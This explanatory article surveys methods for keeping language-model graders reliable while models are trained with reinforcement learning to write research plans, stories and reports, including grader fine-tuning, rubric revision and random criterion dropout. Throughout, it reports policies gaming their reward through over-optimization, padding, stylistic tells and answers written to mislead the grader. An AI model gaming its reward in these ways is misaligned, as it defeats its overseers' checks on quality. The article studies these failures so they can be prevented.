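The method was tested on two tasks. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 received a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment that one researcher could finish in about a week. In the second, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories. In both, the inexpensive grader started as a copy of the policy.

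The "expert" was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans and Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories. It wrote a detailed critique of each output and then gave a score out of 100. The experiments therefore show how well a weak grader can learn to imitate a strong one, but not whether alignment researchers would prefer the resulting plans. Scores might also vary more between human experts than between repeated runs of a single model.

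Because the expert was a model, Ye and Benton could measure the most that training could achieve. They trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. The average score the expert gave rose by 18 points for the plans and 39 for the stories. They counted that gain as 100% and measured how much of it each method that used fewer expert judgements recovered.

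### Whether the grader and the expert reinforce the same outputs

Because GRPO learns only from differences within a group, Ye and Benton compare advantages instead of scores. Suppose an expert and two graders each score the same four plans.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: score | 80 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Expert: advantage | +1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −1.34 |
| Grader A: score | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 |
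| Grader A: advantage | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Grader B: score | 80 | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| Grader B: advantage | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | +1.41 |

The advantage correlation $\rho$ is the average product of the two advantages:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} A_i^{\text{expert}}\, A_i^{\text{grader}}$$

For grader A, the products are 1.80, −0.20, −0.20 and 1.80, so the correlation is 0.80. Grader B's correlation is −0.63. Grader B's scores are closer to the expert's, differing by 15 points on average compared with 22.5 for grader A. But grader B would train the policy to write more plans like the fourth, which the expert liked least.

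The measure follows from how training works. An update changes the probability of each output roughly in proportion to the advantage that the grader gives it. To a first approximation, the expert's average score $J$ then changes by

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A^{\text{grader}} R^{\text{expert}}\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update and $R^{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score. If the grader tends to give positive advantages to outputs that the expert also rates highly, the expert's average should rise. In practice, Ye and Benton average the correlation over many prompts, and a clean estimate takes about 1,000 expert judgements.

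A positive correlation often failed to predict how scores would change. In the story experiments, the approximation usually predicted an improvement even when the expert's scores were falling. One possible reason is that faults such as incoherence, invented facts and excessive length can spread suddenly and outweigh the usual small gains. The correlation also fell during training, so a high value at the start did not guarantee a high value later. It was more useful for choosing between graders built in the same way, since those with higher correlations generally trained better policies.

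### Rewriting the grader's prompt or retraining the grader

The less resource-intensive way to update a grader is to change its prompt. A strong model read ten outputs with critiques by the expert and the grader, then wrote a rubric to bring the grader's judgments closer to the expert's. For the stories, Ye and Benton generated 20 candidate rubrics and averaged the scores from the three with the highest advantage correlations. After every 50 training steps, the expert scored 100 new outputs to check for a decline.

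The more resource-intensive method is to fine-tune the grader to write the expert's critiques and scores itself. Ye and Benton repeated this at fixed intervals with outputs from the latest version of the policy. The table shows how much of the possible gain each method recovered and how its use of expert judgements compared with that of training directly on the expert's scores.

| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
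|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| New rubric from feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For the research plans, rewriting the rubric did no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit grading instructions. New rubrics did help with the stories, but almost all the improvement came from the first one. After that, the policy was writing stories that the grader judged less accurately than it had at the start, and no change of prompt restored that accuracy. Putting complete examples of the expert's grading in a single shared prompt worked less well, because the policy over-optimized sooner.

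Fine-tuning needs a large first batch, because training on a small one made the story grader agree with the expert less than before. The smallest setup started with 3,000 expert judgements and added 1,500 at each update. If human experts spent 15 minutes on each research report, about the fastest pace in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the first batch alone would take 750 hours, not counting time to write critiques.

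The critiques appear to be worth that time. When Ye and Benton discarded them and trained a story grader only to predict the expert's scores, the policy over-optimized within 200 steps of every update. This grader was trained on as many examples as the one that recovered the full gain. But it also scored stories without reasoning first, so the missing critiques may not fully explain the result.

Another version was trained on the critiques without the scores, and it did as well as one trained on both. This approach would suit human experts, who could explain what is wrong with a plan without deciding whether it deserves a 62 or a 68.

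Correcting the grader doesn't necessarily fix a policy that has already over-optimized against it. Ye and Benton found over-optimization difficult to reverse, which is why they checked for it so often when using prompts. Restarting from the original story-writing policy with a grader from a later update recovered the full gain, but restarting with the first fine-tuned grader did not. The later graders had been trained on the earlier policy's mistakes, so they remained accurate when a new policy started to make similar ones. These results come from only one or two runs per method.

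### When judges prefer the machine's version

Published papers contain a great deal of expert writing, which can help correct a grader without new expert labels. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a method for this that Meta first announced in September 2026. They removed a section, such as the introduction or survey of related work, from a well-written paper. A language model then wrote a replacement of about the same length, and a judge compared it with the original.

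GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges, and every judge saw each pair in both orders. The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. When they used rubrics based on a prompt by GPT-5.6, they preferred it every time. A policy trained on such judgments would learn to write less like the experts.

The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that each section should convey, which favoured replacements that summarized the whole paper and penalized authors for leaving details to other sections. A criterion such as "gives the size of every trial" would penalize an abstract that sensibly mentioned only the largest trial.

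To correct this, Li and colleagues revised the instructions for writing rubrics. They gave an optimizer, Kimi-K2.6, the current instructions, the average gap between the scores of human-written and machine-written sections, and the cases where the machine-written section scored higher. It then proposed changes to widen the gap in favour of the human-written sections. The instructions had a maximum length, so the optimizer had to combine or replace requirements instead of just adding more.

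After several revisions, the gap on papers that the optimizer hadn't seen went from −4.2 to +2.76. Most of the change came from the machine-written sections, whose scores fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the experts' scores rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The new criteria rewarded careful selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose. This first test covered only 52 sections from 13 papers.

The method assumes that the published section is better, so an optimizer could succeed by finding criteria that recognize human style. Li and colleagues told the optimizer to avoid "superficial tells" and tested the resulting criteria on papers of different quality. Well-written papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and poorly written ones by 0.37. These margins should have differed less if the criteria had only detected human authorship.

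### Training against the revised criteria

Li and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 paper sections, with a much larger Qwen model as the grader. After one round of training, they revised the criteria again to expose the faults that remained, and trained the policy on both sets of criteria. They kept a third set for testing. GPT-5.6 did the final grading, on a scale where the original human-written sections score 10.

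| Writer | First set of criteria | Second set | Third set, not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

One correction wasn't enough. After the first round, the policy outscored the human authors on the criteria it trained on, but its score fell on the second set and did not improve on the third. The second round reversed that drop and raised its score on the unseen criteria.

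Li and colleagues rank writers by their lowest score on any set, which puts the trained model ahead of Claude 5.5 Opus, 9.6 to 9.4. The two are level on the unseen criteria. Eight of the ten models in the comparison also scored above the human authors on the second set, so a high score on it is not evidence of expert writing. The criteria in that set were meant to expose one policy's faults and may not transfer to other writers.

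The method worked well for continuing stories by established authors, where one round raised the score from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 6.8 for the best other model, Claude 5 Opus. On sections of Wikipedia articles, the trained model improved only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The weak Wikipedia result is more striking because both tests used the same criteria as the training.

Li and colleagues suspect that either the policy or the grader was too weak for the Wikipedia task. The policy received only an article's title and a section heading, so it had to supply the facts from memory. Better criteria can't provide facts that a model doesn't know. A research agent could search for them, but the experiment didn't allow searching.

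The researchers judged 38 pairs of texts without knowing which model had written which text. They preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's for 16 of 18 paper sections and 19 of 20 stories. However, the papers were their own, and they knew which faults the training was supposed to remove. They also didn't compare the trained model's writing with the expert originals or with other leading models.

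On the day of the September announcement, Jason Weston, one of the researchers, wrote that they had "solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) pointed out that the evidence for this claim was those 38 judgements. The full October report describes the human tests as small and preliminary.

The revised criteria also need a capable grader. Qwen3.5-27B still scored machine-written stories and Wikipedia sections above the human ones when it applied them. A frozen copy of the policy would therefore have been a poor grader for these two tasks, although it worked for Goel and colleagues' research plans.

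Even the larger grader missed some changes in style. Training on the story rubric lengthened the average sentence from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human stories. In a small follow-up test, Li and colleagues multiplied the reward by a score from a program that measured how closely features such as sentence length, paragraphing and punctuation matched those of the human text. The average sentence fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. Such a check takes almost no computation, but developers would need to choose reference texts in the right genre to use it for research reports.

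### Why errors at the top of the scale matter most

A policy soon stops producing its worst reports, so it matters little whether the grader can tell a terrible report from a poor one. What the policy learns later depends on how the grader ranks good reports. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) quantified this intuition in *Chasing the Tail*.

They start from the best policy that training with a KL penalty could reach. That policy multiplies the original probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the probability of an output with a reward of 1, relative to one with a reward of 0, grows by a factor of about 148. Errors near the top of the scale therefore have far more influence than errors near the bottom.

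Suppose one grader ranks the better half of a policy's outputs correctly but reverses the order of the worse half, while another does the opposite. The formula in *Chasing the Tail* gives the chance that an output from the trained policy beats one from the original policy.

| Grader | Strong penalty ($\beta = 0.2$) | Weak penalty ($\beta = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks every output correctly | 81% | 95% |
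| Reverses the worse half | 79% | 95% |
| Reverses the better half | 63% | 55% |

The two faulty graders misrank the same number of outputs, but the first does almost no harm. With the second, weakening the penalty makes the result worse because the policy concentrates on the outputs that this grader ranks highest, which are only average. This over-optimization comes entirely from mistakes among the better outputs.

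The calculation assumes that a grader gives equally good outputs the same reward. Real graders also respond to length and style, so a policy can raise its reward in ways the calculation doesn't account for. The result supports spending more effort on distinctions between good outputs, but it doesn't show that errors elsewhere are safe to ignore.

### Adding criteria that separate two good answers

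A rubric often gives two good answers the same score. Zhang and colleagues use these answers to refine it:

1. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the question.
2. A grader scores a pool of answers from strong models with the current rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers, identifies what makes them different and adds or refines criteria to capture it.
4. The cycle repeats with the new rubric.

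In one case, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The refined rubric required an answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one did.

The pool includes answers from other models because the policy rarely produces excellent answers itself. A conventional reward model trained on these answers might learn to recognize the stronger models' style. A criterion about urgent imaging, by contrast, applies to answers in any style.

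Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base with several versions of the rubrics. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last version used a wider range of strong models. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a fully trained version of the same model.

| Rubric | General questions, win rate | Health, win rate | HealthBench score | Finance, win rate |
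|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| One pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| One pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Four pairs of great, varied answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the comparisons used to calculate the win rates. The researchers did this to test whether a rubric captured its author's preferences, but it means the win rates aren't independent evidence of quality. The HealthBench results are more persuasive because physicians wrote those criteria.

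In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained with rubrics refined using four varied pairs declined much later, so the refinements postponed over-optimization but did not eliminate it.

The rubrics also remained poor at telling strong answers apart. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, the initial rubrics picked the one that GPT-4.1 preferred only 40.3% of the time. Refinement with four pairs of great answers raised this to 49.2%, and four varied pairs raised it to 47.9%. Ties counted as errors, so a figure below 50% does not necessarily mean the rubric was worse than guessing. On pairs from the weaker base model, accuracy was between 66% and 70% throughout.

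The main difficulty is finding answers better than the policy's own. A developer training a small model can get them from a larger one. For a leading model, it would be more practical to produce them through extra thinking or rewriting, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Published expert reviews could also be used if they address the same question.

### Making individual criteria harder to exploit

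A grader may credit a review for a fact the review never states, because the grader has read that fact in the criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating reading from checking. The paper deals with questions about images, but the idea also applies to text.

Suppose a criterion requires a review to state that the largest trial had 12,000 patients. In this method, a language model that is not shown the correct number would extract the review's number, and a program would compare it with 12,000. A model would still judge criteria that no program can check, such as whether the review explains why the trials disagree.

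Yu and colleagues tested the grader on ordinary answers and on 1,000 bad answers designed to expose its weaknesses. The table shows its accuracy on the ordinary answers and how often it gave undeserved credit to two kinds of bad answer.

| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Undeserved credit: no final answer | Undeserved credit: written to mislead the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value hidden, program checks | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
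| Correct value visible to the extractor | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

An ordinary accuracy test would barely have shown the difference between these setups, but training a policy with them would expose it. Even the safest setup accepted almost a fifth of the misleading cases.

The same system also changes how scores combine by dividing criteria into essential and additional ones. The reward drops to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. This addresses a weakness that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found in weighted sums, where points from minor criteria can make up for a crucial failure. The rule works only if the policy sometimes meets the essential criteria, because otherwise every reward is zero.

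A third change spreads out scores that bunch near the top. If 92%, 95%, 97% and 99% of the citations in four reports were accurate, the method would typically convert these scores to 0.50, 0.71, 0.86 and 1.00 before adding them to the rest of the reward. This helps when the differences are real but, like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, it can also magnify noise.

With all these changes, the average score on 15 image benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than when training rewarded only correct final answers. That comparison covers all the changes together and only on image benchmarks, so it doesn't show what the zero rule or the spreading of scores would contribute to training on research reports.

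### Leaving out criteria at random

The repair that adds the least computation changes only which criteria count toward the reward, and it needs no extra calls to the grader. *Rubric Dropout* randomly removed about 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward and drew a new selection at every training step. It scored all the outputs in a group on the same criteria, so their scores remained comparable. Because the selection kept changing, the policy could no longer count on a reward every time it used a trick that satisfied one criterion.

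The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on science questions and had a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score its answers on ResearchQA. Over the last 200 of 600 steps, its average score was 50.4 with the full rubric and 57.4 with half the criteria removed. The medical model's average on a difficult part of HealthBench rose from 28.2 to 30.1.

Removing criteria at random slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the score with the full rubric peaked at 67.5 near step 200, then fell by 21.5 points. With half the criteria removed, it peaked at 69.8 at about the same step, then fell by 16.4 points. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have produced a better model than continuing to the end with criteria removed. Random removal is most useful when a stronger grader checks the model too rarely to catch the peak.

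Removing criteria at random also works less well when criteria in a rubric overlap. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the stronger grader's scores further.

Other methods repair the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects defects in a rubric before training starts, so developers could combine it with random removal. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, while keeping the original requirements. Evolving rubrics like those in *DR Tulu* can add a penalty for a new fault soon after it appears. StitchCUDA, a code-writing system described by Chen and colleagues, combines a rubric with tests of whether the code runs correctly, so that superficially meeting the criteria earns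 no reward. There is no equivalent test for a whole research report, but a program can check some of its parts.

### Matching the repair to the fault

A rising exploitation rate or a stalled signal from the policy's own probabilities can indicate that training has gone wrong. Developers also need to read the outputs to choose a fix, because the same fall in quality can have different causes. The table lists four common symptoms.

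| Symptom | How to check | What to change | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports grow longer but no better | Plot length against a reference grader's score, and compare reports of similar length | Enforce a word limit with a program, and reward careful selection | Li and colleagues found that models may spend much of their reasoning on counting words |
| Claims lack support | Open a sample of cited pages, and have a stronger grader recheck credited criteria | Reward supported citations, check extracted facts with a program, and rewrite confident wording neutrally before grading | A citation can support a claim and still come from an unreliable source |
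| Plans become needlessly complex | Ask experts about cost, clarity and feasibility separately from overall quality | Collect written critiques of recent plans, retrain the grader on them, and add criteria for economy | Ye and Benton didn't test whether human experts found the resulting plans easier to carry out |
| Most reports get the same high score | Count groups with identical rewards, and compare the grader's ranking of the best reports with experts' rankings | Compare the best reports to find new criteria, or rank reports in a tournament | Finer distinctions can magnify the grader's noise |
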